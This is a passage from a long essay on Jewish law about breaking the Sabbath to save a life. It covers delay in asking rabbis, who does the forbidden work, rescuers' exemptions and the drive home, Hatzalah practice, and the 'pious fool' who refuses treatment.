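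Medical questions can cause delay too, so the authorities limit how far people should go to ask them. Melamed, in *Danger to Life Supersedes Shabbat*, tells people who are unsure whether someone is in danger to ask a nearby doctor, nurse or medic, or to telephone a doctor if nobody suitable is nearby. Orthodox Jews do not ordinarily use a telephone on the Sabbath, so Melamed is permitting one violation to find out whether others are necessary. If the situation is still unclear, they should break the Sabbath as a precaution. Abraham likewise says in his lecture that fetching a doctor is sensible, but asking a rabbi whether one may do so only adds a step.

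People may also properly ask a rabbi before an emergency arises. On a Wednesday, the family of a man with heart disease can ask whether they may call an ambulance on the Sabbath, who should travel with him and what to do about the telephone afterward. Nobody is waiting for help then, so asking is proper even if the same words would amount to bloodshed during an emergency on the Sabbath. Such questions also make up for any teaching the rabbi has neglected.

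People should also ask when nobody thinks a life is in danger. The ban on medicine for minor complaints still applies then, so the answer may be no. The Jerusalem Talmud follows its line about bloodshed, and a ruling that adult Jews should do the work of rescue themselves, with a story about a fire in the courtyard of Yose ben Simai. Soldiers from Sepphoris came to put it out on the Sabbath, and he would not let them. A cloud appeared and put out the fire, and after the Sabbath he sent the soldiers money. The sages said only that he had not needed to stop them. The notes on dafyomi.co.il explain that no life was at risk, so there was nothing to accuse him of.

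The difficult case is a dangerous illness that leaves some time to ask. Yechiel Michel Epstein, who wrote the legal code *Arukh HaShulchan* in the late nineteenth century, is the usual authority for consulting a rabbi when the delay carries no risk. For example, a diabetic may realize at noon that his insulin will run out late that night. He needs more before morning but has several hours to ask how best to get it. Yehoshua Neuwirth, the author of a modern guide to Sabbath law, added that if no rabbi can be reached, those caring for a patient should do whatever they think his health requires, even if they doubt that the law permits it or that it is urgent.

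Shneur Zalman likewise rules that people should wait briefly if this adds no danger and lets them treat the patient without breaking the Sabbath at all.

These rulings are in some tension with the case of the locked door, where the child also seemed safe for the moment. The two can be reconciled if "no risk" means that people know the delay is harmless. The man outside the door does not know this, because he cannot see into the room. The diabetic can measure his supply, and his doctor has explained his illness to him. Anyone who only hopes that the patient can wait is in the same position as the man at the door.

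### Mistakes and excuses

Abraham accepts that a rule against asking permission will lead to mistakes, such as driving a man to the hospital on the Sabbath for indigestion. A bystander who acts at once risks breaking the Sabbath unnecessarily, while one who stops to ask risks returning too late to save someone in real danger. Rabbinic law had remedies for breaking the Sabbath in error but none for a death, and Abraham considers the risk of delay worse.

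He also rejects the idea that the one who asks is being strict, because being lenient about the Sabbath in such a case means being strict about human life. The bystander who goes to the rabbi may feel cautious, but he is being strict about the Sabbath and lenient about the life at risk.

One of Abraham's students raised a different mistake, in which the rescuer harms the patient by doing the wrong thing. An untrained person can injure someone by moving him, and a rabbi cannot help with that danger. Abraham answered that a person must always act responsibly and should bring a doctor if he is worried about what to do, but must not stand there wavering. Some modern equipment reduces this worry. An automated defibrillator checks the heart's rhythm and gives a shock only if one is needed, so a bystander who attaches it to a man who has merely fainted is unlikely to hurt him.

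Abuse is a more serious objection than error, because the person who decides that there is danger may want to drive on the Sabbath, and no court reviews his decision beforehand. The codes limit abuse by excluding discomfort and illnesses that people know can wait, and by not letting a layman overrule an expert who sees no danger. Melamed offers a test that is hard to cheat, asking whether people would drop everything for the illness on an ordinary day, even in the middle of important work or a child's wedding. If a father would stay at the wedding despite a pain in his chest, he may not drive to the hospital for the same pain on the Sabbath.

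A determined person can still lie about his symptoms under this rule. Requiring a rabbi's permission would not prevent that, since he could tell the rabbi the same lie. It would mainly delay honest people, especially the most scrupulous, who are the least likely to abuse the rule.

### Bloodshed without a penalty

The person who asks a rabbi before saving a life "sheds blood", but he is not a murderer in the legal sense. In a passage quoted in Sefaria's *לא תעמוד על דם רעך* ("Do not stand by your neighbor's blood"), Rambam rules that a court puts to death someone who has killed deliberately and in front of witnesses. The asker has killed nobody with his own hands, and he was hoping to help. The English translation of Shneur Zalman's code accordingly softens the phrase, adding in brackets that such a person "is considered as if he" sheds blood, although the Hebrew has no "as if".

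The accusation is serious even though it carries no penalty. Rambam explains elsewhere in his laws of murder that a court does not flog someone who stands by while another person dies, because the general rule is to flog only for forbidden acts, and the bystander has not acted. He adds that the offence is still grave, since whoever destroys one life has, as it were, destroyed a whole world.

Jewish law also uses the language of bloodshed for others who fail to prevent a death. Karo applies it to a physician who withholds treatment (Yoreh De'ah 336:1). Spira notes on Daat Torah that the Mishnah comes close to applying it to a town's elders if a stranger they let leave without an escort is later found murdered on the road. Neither the physician nor the elders caused the death, but they had a duty that might have prevented it, as does the bystander under Leviticus 19:16.

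The wording also suits the person it is aimed at. The asker hesitates because he fears committing a grave sin, and telling him that a rescue is permitted may not move him, since he can always reply that it is safer to check. The saying equates asking with bloodshed, so checking is not safe either. By his own standards, bloodshed is a worse sin than breaking the Sabbath, because a Jew may not commit murder even to stay alive.

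The accusation also does not depend on whether the patient dies. The rabbis wrote that the one who asks sheds blood, and they did not limit this to cases where he comes back too late. The nine runners whose figs turned out to be unnecessary kept their exemption because of what they had reason to believe when they set out. By the same reasoning, a bystander who leaves a man in possible danger to ask for permission is at fault even if he returns to find the man well.

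## Rules that remove a rescuer's reasons to hold back

The accusation of bloodshed appeals to a bystander's conscience, but he may also have ordinary reasons to hold back. A non-Jew standing next to him could do the work without breaking the Sabbath. He may have to pay for whatever he damages on the way. If the patient is in another town, the bystander may have to stay there until nightfall. The rabbis made rules about all of these concerns and often defended them by pointing to the next emergency rather than the present one.

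### Who does the work

The Sabbath laws do not bind non-Jews and do not yet bind Jewish children, so a household could avoid an offence by having one of them light the fire. When a patient was in danger, however, the rabbis rejected this approach in a baraita (Yoma 84b) and gave the work to *gedolei Yisrael*, which can mean "the great ones of Israel" or simply "adult Jews".

Rambam chose the first meaning and added the sages, so the most learned people present should break the Sabbath themselves. Otherwise, people might "come to regard Sabbath observance as a trivial matter", in the translation by the Schlesinger Institute, a center for Jewish medical ethics. Onlookers who see a child light the stove may conclude that lighting stoves on the Sabbath is not very serious, but if the town's rabbi lights it, they will realize that he would only do so in an emergency. Rabbi Avihud Schwartz adds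 in a 2021 Hebrew lecture that many commentators took Rambam to be telling communal leaders to set an example by acting promptly.

Nachmanides chose the second meaning and had the opposite worry. In his discussion, available on Sefaria, he says that onlookers who see the work given to a non-Jew may think the rabbis permit the work only reluctantly, and may then neglect a patient. He also worried that the helpers might hesitate. Women may act if they happen to be there, and so may Samaritans, who keep the Torah but not the rabbis' traditions. But nobody should single them out, because they may suspect that the men are protecting themselves at the helpers' expense and hesitate to act.

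Rambam feared that people would break the Sabbath too easily, while Nachmanides feared that they would be too slow to break it to save a life. Both fears are reasonable, and having a respected adult do the work openly helps with both.

Other medieval authorities focused more on delay. The Tosafot, glosses by French and German scholars, explain the rule by the concern that a non-Jew might be slow. Asher ben Jehiel, a German rabbi who moved to Spain, applied the rule even when a child is ready to help. He argued that on another Sabbath there may be no child in the room, and someone will go looking for one while the patient gets worse.

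### When a non-Jew would be just as quick

In the *Shulchan Arukh* (Orach Chayim 328:12), Joseph Karo followed the baraita. Moses Isserles (Rema) added another opinion, which he said was the custom. Under that opinion, a non-Jew should do the work if he can do it with no delay at all, and a Jew who can do it in an unusual manner without delay should do it that way. A forbidden act done in an unusual manner is generally only a rabbinic offence.

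Isserles found the first half of this in the work of Eliezer ben Joel HaLevi, a German authority of around 1200, who thought the praise for the zealous one applied only where a non-Jew would take a little longer. Schwartz notes that Isserles had admitted in an earlier book that this view contradicted the baraita, but thought people followed it anyway.

His ruling makes sense if one considers only the patient in the room. The stove comes on just as soon whoever lights it, and if a non-Jew does, no Jew breaks a biblical prohibition. Anyone who thinks danger merely suspends the Sabbath prohibition will want to avoid an unnecessary violation.

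David ha-Levi Segal (1586–1667), known as Taz after his commentary on the code, found the ruling astonishing. He was willing to suppose that this patient would lose nothing, but he was also concerned about the onlookers. YUTorah's *Saving a Life on Shabbat Part II* (2005) explains that, in his view, every emergency is also informal training for everyone present. People who see a Jew stand back while a non-Jew does the work may think that a Jew is forbidden to do it, and may one day wait for a non-Jew when none is there. Segal dismissed the appeal to custom, saying that this was not a custom of the pious. He also said that anyone who does use a non-Jew should announce that a Jew may do the same work.

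The announcement is a sensible compromise because it answers most of the objection without requiring a Jew to do the work. Shneur Zalman of Liadi adopted it. He reported that people in his region followed Isserles, but he thought it would be better if they didn't, since people might draw the wrong conclusion from what they saw.

Later authorities continued to disagree. Yechiel Michel Epstein sided with Segal, while the *Mishnah Berurah* leans toward Isserles unless there is even a remote risk of delay. Sephardic Jews, whose communities trace their customs to Spain and the Middle East, generally follow Karo. Community Magazine's *Medical Halacha* cites Ovadia Yosef, a Sephardic chief rabbi of Israel, who ruled that a Jewish adult should act because searching for a non-Jew could endanger the patient. His contemporary Ben Zion Abba Shaul thought that a person should rush to perform so great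 a commandment instead of looking for someone else to do it.

The two sides are closer on care that can wait. Epstein preferred a non-Jew to light a fire for a patient who needed warmth, unless a doctor said the fire was needed at once. The Schlesinger Institute says that even on the stricter reading of the baraita, a Jew should not write down a patient's pulse or switch off a light so the patient can sleep, at least not directly. These jobs are not part of the urgent treatment, and there is time to find someone else to do them.

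A rescuer who follows Isserles has to judge whether there will be any delay, and he can get this wrong. Rabbi Yair Hoffman reports that some authorities therefore tell ambulance volunteers to treat every life-threatening case as if each second counted, and not to look for a non-Jew to act instead or for a milder way of acting, even if there seems to be time. Ambulance manuals attribute this advice to Moshe Feinstein (1895–1986), a leading authority in New York, though Hoffman could not find it in his writings.

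Acting in an unusual manner is easier to justify than looking for a non-Jew, because it need not take time. Asher ben Jehiel pointed this out about the friend who carries oil in her hair to a woman in labor. The friend is coming anyway, so nobody has to go and find her. Chukai Chaim's *Hilchos Shabbos Pertaining to Hatzolah* (2022), a rabbinic guide for Jewish volunteer ambulance services, usually called Hatzalah ("rescue"), gives a modern equivalent. It says that callers in an emergency should dial normally, but if they have a little time, they should lift the receiver with both hands and press the buttons with a knuckle or a spoon. It also says they should hang up afterward, even though this uses the telephone again, because the dispatcher may need to call back for directions.

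### Broken jars

A rescuer may also worry about having to pay for damage. Suppose a man is chasing someone to kill him, and a passer-by runs after the attacker and smashes some jars on the way. The Talmud exempts the passer-by from paying for the jars, whether they belong to the attacker, the victim or somebody else (Sanhedrin 74a, quoted in translation in Daat Torah's *Rule Exception or Precedent*, 2024).

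A rescuer who damages someone's property while saving another person from an attacker does not have to pay for it. The rabbis admitted that strict law would make him pay, since someone who damages another person's property to save himself has to pay. They exempted the rescuer because otherwise nobody would save another person from an attacker.

The rule for people who save themselves was disputed. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Using Another's Property to Save Yourself (60b)*, from an Israeli religious academy, sets out two readings of a question that King David put to the high court. Rashi thought that a person may not destroy someone else's property to save himself, apparently even if his life is in danger and he intends to pay. The Tosafot thought that he obviously may. He does not get the rescuer's exemption on either reading, probably because he does not need the encouragement. A man running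 from a killer will break his neighbor's jars even if he has to pay for them, but a passer-by who expects a bill may decide not to help.

Unlike the Sabbath rules, this exemption can leave other people with a loss. If a rescuer breaks a stranger's jars, the stranger cannot recover their value from him. The rabbis were willing to make an uninvolved person bear this loss so that rescuers would not hesitate.

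### The way home

A rescuer who has traveled far on the Sabbath has another problem once the patient is safe. A Jew may not ordinarily walk more than 2,000 cubits (roughly a kilometer) beyond where he is spending the Sabbath. If he goes further without permission, he has to stay within four cubits (about two meters) of where he stops.

Witnesses who came to Jerusalem to report the new moon, which set the dates of the festivals, had to stay in the courtyard where they testified until the end of the day. They may have been the first people to complain of this kind of restriction. Rabban Gamliel the Elder, a first-century leader, allowed them to walk 2,000 cubits in any direction. The Mishnah (Rosh Hashanah 2:5) extends this permission to a midwife and to people who come to save others from a fire, bandits, a river or a collapsed building.

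Another, more lenient passage (Eruvin 4:3) allows all who go out to save lives to return to their place, and mentions no distance. The rabbis of the Babylonian Talmud offered two explanations for the conflict (Eruvin 45a), which Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Returning from Operational and Rescue Activities (1) on Shabbat* sets out.

On the first explanation, the passage lets rescuers carry their weapons home, but they still may not walk more than 2,000 cubits. Fighters used to leave their weapons in a house beside the town wall when they came back. Once, enemies recognized and chased them, and they all pushed into the house to get the weapons. More of them died in the crush than were killed by the enemy, and after that the rabbis let fighters keep their weapons with them. On the second explanation, rescuers may travel the whole way home, but only if the enemy has won and it is dangerous to stay.

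Both explanations depend on a danger that has not yet passed. Rambam gives a different reason. After telling Jews to set out at once to relieve a besieged town, he writes that they may return home armed "so that they not stumble in the future" (Sabbath 2:23), that is, so that they do not stay home the next time. In a later chapter (27:17), he allows the long journey only where staying is dangerous. Commentators have tried to reconcile the two rulings.

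Rambam's phrase comes from another story about the new moon (Rosh Hashanah 1:6). More than forty pairs of witnesses were traveling to Jerusalem on the Sabbath, and Rabbi Akiva stopped them at Lod because enough others must already have arrived. Rabban Gamliel, the Elder's grandson, sent him a message that if he held back the crowd, he would cause them to stumble in the future. Gamliel's message goes further than the reward for the nine runners with unneeded figs, who had thought the patient might need them. Everyone at Lod could work out that the court did not need more witnesses, but Gamliel still wanted them to go on, so that people would keep coming in months when the court did need them.

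### Feinstein and Auerbach

Cars made the question harder because driving is a biblical offence, whereas walking too far is usually a rabbinic one. Rabbis had to decide whether concern about future rescues could override a biblical prohibition once the current rescue was over.

Moses Sofer (1762–1839), a leading rabbi in Hungary, had said it could. Solomon Kluger, a younger contemporary in Galicia, disagreed and also doubted that the danger existed. He thought saving a life was so great a commandment that no God-fearing doctor would refuse to go just because he could not get home afterward.

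Feinstein sided with Sofer and allowed Hatzalah volunteers to drive home after a Sabbath call so that they would not drop out (*Igrot Moshe*, Orach Chayim 4:80). Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Returning from Operational and Rescue Activities (2) on Shabbat* explains that he granted the chance of a volunteer neglecting a later call might be small. But people dig through rubble on the Sabbath when the chance of saving a life is even smaller, so he thought this chance should count too.

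Shlomo Zalman Auerbach (1910–1995), a leading authority in Jerusalem, disagreed in print after asking Feinstein's permission to publish. Unlike Kluger, he accepted that the danger was real. He wrote that "many light-minded physicians" might refuse a call if they could not drive home, but that he could not permit a biblical offence because of them.

He also argued from the sources. The Tosafot compare the rescuer's return to several cases in which the rabbis let people finish a task in a forbidden way so that they would be willing to begin it. All of those cases involve rabbinic prohibitions. Nachmanides likewise assumed that Gamliel the Elder could let witnesses walk 2,000 cubits only because biblical law did not forbid it.

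Auerbach did not reach this position easily. In a Hebrew chapter on doctors returning from Sabbath calls, a scholar recalls persuading him in the summer of 1980 that they could drive back. Some months later, Auerbach partly withdrew his agreement. He now thought concern for the future could override biblical law only when every Jew had to take part, as in a war, and not when the duty fell on particular people such as doctors. After seeing Feinstein's ruling, he said he was unsure whether to give up this objection, but he eventually published it.

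The same scholar thinks Auerbach's sources do not settle the matter, because they concern Gamliel the Elder's concession, which removed a rabbinic restriction for every rescuer, whether or not the restriction would have deterred him. Rambam's reason is that a future patient may die, and danger to life overrides biblical prohibitions as well as rabbinic ones. The case of the witnesses at Lod supports this reading, because their journey to Jerusalem was long enough by Rambam's measure to break biblical law.

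Auerbach's remark about light-minded doctors is the weakest part of his case. The lecturer at Yeshivat Har Etzion points out that rabbis let guards work at Sabbath sports events because people could get hurt, even though the crowd should not be there. Similarly, a patient who is likely to die because his doctor is selfish is still in danger. Having to stay away from home can also deter a doctor who isn't selfish. An army commander told the lecturer that he would like to check on his soldiers on the Sabbath, which could help their mission, but would not go if he then had to stay away from his family. He had no obligation to go, and the lecturer told him that he could make the visit and drive home.

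Eliezer Waldenberg, a rabbi who answered medical questions in Jerusalem, had accepted Kluger's view that doctors would come regardless, but he softened his position after hearing from a doctor. Mordechai Goodman's 2019 Hebrew article on how these rulings changed describes the doctor's letter, which reached Waldenberg in the mid-1990s. The doctor wrote that he would go at once to a clear emergency, but that in borderline cases, knowing he could not get home might affect whether he went to the hospital at all.

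Waldenberg kept his principle but suggested that the doctor work around it by holding fixed Sabbath consulting hours at home, so that a dangerously ill patient might be waiting there when the doctor finished at the hospital. He added that the doctor could also rely on Feinstein.

The doctor and the commander both wanted permission, so their testimony is not neutral, but it is still better evidence than Kluger's confidence in how pious doctors behave. As one would expect, the doctor's letter places the risk in cases that seem less urgent. Few people would leave a man in cardiac arrest to avoid a long walk, but it is much easier to decide that a stomach pain can wait until evening.

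### What ambulance services do

Most Hatzalah organizations arrange for a non-Jew to drive their members home, according to *Driving Home After Responding to an Emergency*, from OU Torah, the educational arm of an American Orthodox organization. Asking a non-Jew to do forbidden work is only a rabbinic offence, so even those who follow Auerbach can accept this arrangement. If no non-Jewish driver is available, some services let the volunteer drive himself. Others require him to stay until the Sabbath ends, unless the area is unsafe or another patient needs him.

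Chukai Chaim is more lenient about the last resort, describing a consensus that a volunteer may drive home if no non-Jew is available and staying where he is would be hard. His case is stronger if he is on duty and many hours of the Sabbath remain, since he may get another call, and weaker if he is off duty or nightfall is near. Each service should have its supervising rabbi set a protocol so that volunteers do not make up their own rules.

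The services also have to decide whether the first of several volunteers to arrive should radio the others to turn back if he needs no help. Chukai Chaim reports that most authorities oppose this, because using the radio would be an offence, while the volunteers on the road do nothing wrong as long as they think the patient needs them. Others say he should call, because volunteers will become reluctant to go out if they know that they will often drive for nothing and that nobody will tell them. Peninei Halakha's *Driving Home on Shabbat* similarly says that a family must cancel an ambulance it no longer needs, because another patient may need it and because false alarms teach crews to take Sabbath calls less seriously.

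Dispatchers work on the same principle. They must send someone to every medical call unless it is completely clear that there is no danger, because a person who phones on the Sabbath has probably not done so lightly. Chukai Chaim describes one exception, a woman who called Hatzalah on the Sabbath to ask for a plumber, arguing that the leak could flood the house and endanger life.

Volunteers can avoid some Sabbath violations by preparing on Friday. In The Jerusalem Post's *That time when I lost my parking spot in Jerusalem on Shabbat*, a volunteer with the Israeli service United Hatzalah describes how to set up a car beforehand so that its electrical devices come on together or not at all. This reduces the offence without delaying the patient's care. Services can also teach the public in advance. Before its launch, Hatzalah Cleveland told people in *Calling Hatzalah on Shabbos* (2025) that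 they must telephone for help in any potentially life-threatening situation, even on the Sabbath.

### How much a future rescue can justify

Rabbi Shaul Yisraeli, later a member of Israel's Supreme Rabbinical Court, defended the broadest version of the principle in a reply to Chief Rabbi Isaac Herzog about whether police could drive back to base on the Sabbath after an emergency. Yisraeli treated the return journey as preparation for the next rescue, which might not happen without it. He held that even a one-in-a-thousand chance was enough to permit the drive, although nobody could say when that rescue would be or whom it would save.

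Letting volunteers drive home after a Sabbath call may be justified even if it rarely saves a life. Suppose an ambulance service answers 1,000 Sabbath calls a year, and volunteers drive home after each one. If a ban on driving home led them to miss 2 percent of the calls, and 5 percent of those patients died as a result, the ban would cause 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 1 death a year. Allowing the drives would therefore mean a thousand otherwise forbidden journeys to save one person. Rambam was willing to break a hundred Sabbaths for one patient, and someone who agrees with him has no obvious reason to refuse a thousand short drives.

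If volunteers missed only one call in a thousand, the ban would lead to one death every twenty years, and the service would make 20,000 drives to prevent it. Yisraeli's reasoning would still permit those drives. It would also seem to permit a volunteer to drive to his brother's house for lunch if he would otherwise quit the service. Waldenberg warned against this kind of expansion, saying that most biblical Sabbath prohibitions would lapse wherever there was a hospital. Yisraeli himself said that only a great court could decide to apply the principle more widely than the ancient rabbis had.

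Rabbis who accept the permission to return home on the Sabbath limit it to people whom a ban would deter from going next time. Peninei Halakha does not extend it to patients or the relatives who come with them, because people will go to a hospital for their own sake however hard it is to get home. Chukai Chaim likewise excludes an ordinary person who helps once and is not regularly called out. Sofer refused it to a Jewish doctor who treated non-Jews on the Sabbath because turning them away would have put him in danger. Such a doctor would go next time anyway. Netanel Auerbach explains in a Hebrew lecture that Feinstein distinguished between short and long missions. Someone who left home expecting to be away for the whole Sabbath may not drive back, since the prospect of staying away did not stop him from going.

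These limits keep the principle from justifying everything, and they exclude the volunteer's lunch at his brother's house, which has nothing to do with the rescue. They also leave room for solutions that break fewer rules. If a non-Jewish driver is waiting outside, the volunteer can get home without driving himself, so he has no reason to refuse the next call.

Feinstein's reasoning is harder to reconcile. According to YUTorah, he thought that concern for later patients could outweigh Isserles's preference for a non-Jew only because that preference was a stringency and not a duty. Yet he let the same concern outweigh a biblical prohibition when volunteers wanted to drive home. He could answer that a volunteer who spends Sabbath after Sabbath away from his family is much more likely to give up than an onlooker is to draw the wrong lesson from a stove. But then the size of the risk matters,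 and a one-in-a-thousand chance will not always be enough.

The hardest case is a volunteer who is sure he would answer every call even if he always had to walk home. The scholar who debated with Auerbach thinks such a person may choose not to drive home, and perhaps is not permitted to, since forbidding him would not endanger any patient. This follows from the principle, but it assumes the volunteer knows himself well. Rabbi Asher Weiss, a contemporary authority in Jerusalem, tells of an observant doctor who used to drive to dangerously ill patients on the Sabbath and then walk home. Rabbi Yitzchak Zev Soloveitchik, known as the Brisker Rav, ordered her to stop walking and drive home. He thought the long walk would affect her judgment about whether a patient needed her, even if she never noticed the effect.

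## The pious fool and the patient who refuses treatment

The doctor who walked home after her Sabbath calls was being stricter than the law required, and Soloveitchik stopped her because a patient might one day suffer for it. In the Talmud, a person whose religious scruples cause serious harm is a *chasid shoteh*, a pious fool. Its rabbis applied the term mainly to people who let someone else die. Later authorities applied it to the patient who would rather die than let anyone break the Sabbath for him, and they judged him severely even though he risks only his own life.

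### The man on the riverbank

Rabbi Joshua, who taught around the year 100, listed four kinds of people who "erode the world": the pious fool, the cunning scoundrel, the abstinent woman, and people who injure themselves out of false abstinence. He did not explain the term "pious fool", so the rabbis of the Babylonian Talmud gave an example (Sotah 21b, translated in Hadran's *Sotah 21*). A woman is drowning in a river, and a man on the bank says it would be improper to look at her and pull her out.

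The pious fool would normally be right to look away from an undressed woman. But saving a life overrides modesty, as it overrides the Sabbath, and Leviticus 19:16 obliges him to save her.

The Jerusalem Talmud (Sotah 3:4) describes a man who does intend to help. He is wearing tefillin when he sees a child drowning. Jewish men strap these small leather boxes, which contain handwritten passages from the Bible, to the arm and head for prayer. Water would ruin them, so he decides to take them off before he jumps in. In the version in OU Torah's *Foolish Piety*, the child has drowned by the time they are off. The man knew he had to save the child and was wrong only about what to do first.

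In another case from the same passage, a man is chasing a betrothed girl to rape her. Jewish law requires a bystander to kill the attacker if nothing else will stop him. Friedman's *pious fool as a Jewish humour trope* explains that the pious fool does nothing because he does not want to commit murder. Most people would sympathize with him more than with the man in tefillin, but he still leaves the girl unprotected.

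In the last case, which involves no danger, a man sees a fine fruit on his tree and rushes to give it to charity without first setting aside the tithes, according to Steinsaltz Center's *Sotah 21a-b* (2015). He acts quickly, so hesitation cannot be what defines a pious fool. Each of these men attends to one religious concern and neglects a duty that the law puts ahead of it.

Pinhas Epstein, a commentator whom the Steinsaltz Center cites, asked why the man on the riverbank is called only a fool. He stood idly by while a woman died, which ought to make him wicked. One answer is that other people nearby can save her, so his fault is that he did not hurry to do it himself. This would explain the milder word, but it does not fit the man in tefillin, whose delay leads to the child's death.

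The word *shoteh* ("fool") seems more likely to describe how the man reasons than how guilty he is. Joshua says that both the scoundrel and the pious fool erode the world, but the scoundrel knows what he is doing, while the pious fool believes he is serving God. *Shoteh* is still a harsh word, since it is also the legal term for an insane person and the ordinary adjective for a mad dog. Friedman adds that, according to the Talmud, an ignorant man cannot be truly pious, and people should not live near one who tries to be. The man on the riverbank knows that he should not look at the woman but does not know when that rule stops applying.

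### A beggar and a loaded donkey

A person can also fail to save a life because he delays, even when no religious scruple holds him back. The Babylonian Talmud (Ta'anit 21a) describes Nahum of Gamzu, a first-century teacher, lying in a dilapidated house, blind, without hands or feet, and covered in boils. His students asked how this could have happened to such a righteous man, and he said he had brought it on himself.

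Nahum had been traveling to his father-in-law's house with three donkeys loaded with food, drink and delicacies. A poor man stopped him and asked for food. Nahum told him to wait until he had unloaded the donkey, and the man died before he had finished. Nahum threw himself on the body and prayed to lose the eyes, hands and legs that had shown the man no pity. He had no peace until he had prayed for the boils as well.

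Nahum had no doubt that he was allowed to feed the man, and he did not stop to ask anyone. He agreed at once and began by unloading his donkey. It is unclear whether he did anything wrong, since he may have had to do that to reach the food. The rabbis report only how he judged himself and do not say what he should have done instead. His fault is plainer in the Jerusalem Talmud's version (Pe'ah 8:9), where he tells a beggar covered in boils that he will give him something on the way back, and returns to find him dead.

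The rabbis do not call Nahum a pious fool, and he does not fit the description, because he was not putting another duty first. But stopping to unload a donkey endangers a starving man as much as stopping to take off tefillin would.

OU Torah tells a story about Israel Meir Kagan, who wrote the *Mishnah Berurah*. One Friday night he noticed that his guests looked hungry, so he began the blessing over the wine as soon as he came home and left out the song with which Jews customarily welcome the Sabbath angels. He explained that the angels were not hungry and could wait. No life was at stake, but Kagan had noticed that keeping his custom would make his guests wait longer to eat.

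### From a neighbor's life to one's own

The Mishnah lists people who injure themselves alongside the pious fool, and later authorities gradually extended the term to cover self-harm. According to the Steinsaltz Center, Rambam included anyone excessively concerned with stringencies. OU Torah reports that he also used the term for someone who makes himself poor by giving all his money to charity. Menachem Meiri, a thirteenth-century Provençal commentator, gave the example of a man who fasts every day.

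Radbaz, in *Responsa du Radbaz tome 3, réponse 627*, applied the term "pious fool" to a man who risks his life for somebody else. The question was whether a person must let others cut off one of his limbs to stop them from killing another man. Radbaz answered that the law does not require it. He wrote that the laws of the Torah have to agree with reason, and that nobody could suppose they oblige a man to let himself be blinded or maimed. Giving up the limb anyway is an act of piety, and he admired anyone who could bear it. But if losing the limb might kill him, the man is a pious fool, because his own possible death counts for more than the other man's certain one. Radbaz took this risk seriously because he had seen someone bleed to death from light scratches on the ear, made to draw a little blood.

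A patient who refuses treatment on the Sabbath has a weaker case than this volunteer, who would at least be saving someone. If it is foolish to risk one's life for another person, risking it for a Sabbath that the law has set aside hardly seems wise.

The codes of the following centuries condemn the patient directly. Shneur Zalman of Liadi called his refusal a "ludicrous" piety and wanted others to treat the patient anyway. The English wording comes from *The obligation to desecrating Shabbos in order to help save someone's life*, a modern summary of his rulings. Shlomo Ganzfried, in *Kitzur Shulchan Aruch*, a short code written in Hungary in 1864 for ordinary households, called it a grave sin to carry piety "to the point of idiocy" (92:1) and applied Genesis 9:5 to such a patient: "Only of the blood of your lives will I demand an account."

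A note in *Laws Concerning One Who is Critically Ill and One Forced to Transgress*, an annotated English edition of Ganzfried's chapter, explains that the rabbis took that verse as the prohibition of suicide. The comparison is not exact, because someone who commits suicide usually wants to die, whereas this patient would be glad to live if no one had to light a fire for him. Ganzfried evidently thought that a person has to answer for his own blood whatever his reason for losing it.

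Ovadia Yosef used even harsher terms in *Chazon Ovadia*, his work on the Sabbath laws. Hidabroot's *When Saving a Life Overrides Religious Commandments* reports that he called the patient a pious fool and a shedder of blood, responsible for his own death. The Jerusalem Talmud had accused the bystander who stops to ask of shedding another person's blood.

### The Riva's last fast

In a passage translated in Yeshivat Har Etzion's *The Polemic with the Non-Believers Regarding Pikuach Nefesh*, Nachmanides wrote that not breaking the Sabbath for a dangerously ill person is nowhere considered pious. He repeated the praise for the one who hurries and added that the one who holds back is answerable "for his life". The first part seems to be about the rescuer, but Yosef applied the passage to the patient as well, and the last words suit the patient at least as well as a bystander.

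One famous scholar, however, did refuse. Isaac ben Asher of Speyer, known as the Riva, was an early member of the Tosafist school in the twelfth century. When Yom Kippur came during his last illness, his doctors told him that he would certainly die if he fasted and might live if he ate. He answered with a rule from property disputes, that a claim made with certainty comes before an uncertain one. He did not eat, and he died of the illness. The story appears in the rulings of Menahem Recanati, an Italian rabbi who lived more than a century later, so some details may have changed.

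The Riva seems to have meant that his duty to fast was certain, while the benefit of eating was only possible. This is a poor argument in Jewish law, which sets aside both the Sabbath and the fast for possible benefits. Every treatment is uncertain to some degree. Abraham Isaac Kook, the first Ashkenazi chief rabbi of Palestine, thought this uncertainty was why the Torah had to give physicians explicit permission to heal. *Against Medical Advice* (Fink, 1998) translates his explanation that medical theory might be mistaken, but people have no other option.

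When asked whether the Riva had acted correctly, Radbaz replied that it would be wrong to learn anything from him in practice (III:444). Even a doubt on top of a doubt is enough to set aside Yom Kippur, and so is the chance of living a little longer. But Radbaz did not say that the Riva had sinned. He suggested that perhaps the Riva could feel that he was going to die even if he ate, since "the heart knows the bitterness of its soul" (Proverbs 14:10). In that case, the Riva was relying on certain knowledge of his own body over his doctors' uncertain hope.

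This generous reading is difficult to fit with the law. The rabbis of the Talmud cited the same verse for the opposite purpose, to let a patient eat, and they gave his knowledge of himself much less weight when he refused food. If a patient says he needs food on Yom Kippur, he gets it even if a hundred experts disagree. But if a doctor says the patient needs food and the patient says he doesn't, the household feeds him, because the illness may have affected his judgment. Nachmanides collected these rulings in *Torat HaAdam, The Gate of Malady, The Matter of Danger*, along with one from the Jerusalem Talmud that a patient who says he can fast is still fed if the doctor is unsure.

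Radbaz's explanation also requires that the food would not have kept the Riva alive even briefly, because Radbaz counted a brief extension of life as enough. Meiri explained that so short a time matters because a dying person can use it to repent.

Radbaz seems to have wanted to protect a great man's reputation without letting anyone imitate him. His excuse does this rather well, since it rests on something only the Riva could have known. Another patient can claim the Riva's example only if he is sure that eating would not help him, and in that case he is not giving up his life for the fast.

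The Riva may instead have been following the custom of his region. *The Obligation to Heal and Patient Autonomy in Jewish Law* (1998) cites an article by E. Ben Shlomo that treats his conduct as typical of German Jews and contrasts it with a Sephardic approach. If this is right, Radbaz, who was born in Spain and lived in Egypt, was judging another community's standards. But the difference did not survive in the later codes. Shneur Zalman and Ganzfried, both Ashkenazic, condemn refusal as firmly as Yosef does.

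Radbaz ended his answer by saying that he had already considered such a case and concluded that refusing was not pious. He probably meant the responsum that later authorities cite as IV:67, about a patient who would not let people break the Sabbath for him. The best precedent for the patient's refusal was martyrdom. Karo's code lets a Jew choose death over breaking any commandment if a persecutor is trying to make him betray his religion, although Rambam forbade even this. According to the summary of Shneur Zalman's code, Radbaz answered that a martyr sanctifies God's name by dying rather than giving in to someone who is attacking his faith. An illness is not an attack on anyone's faith, so the patient's death would not sanctify God's name, and he may not be stringent with himself.

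### A commandment to break the Sabbath

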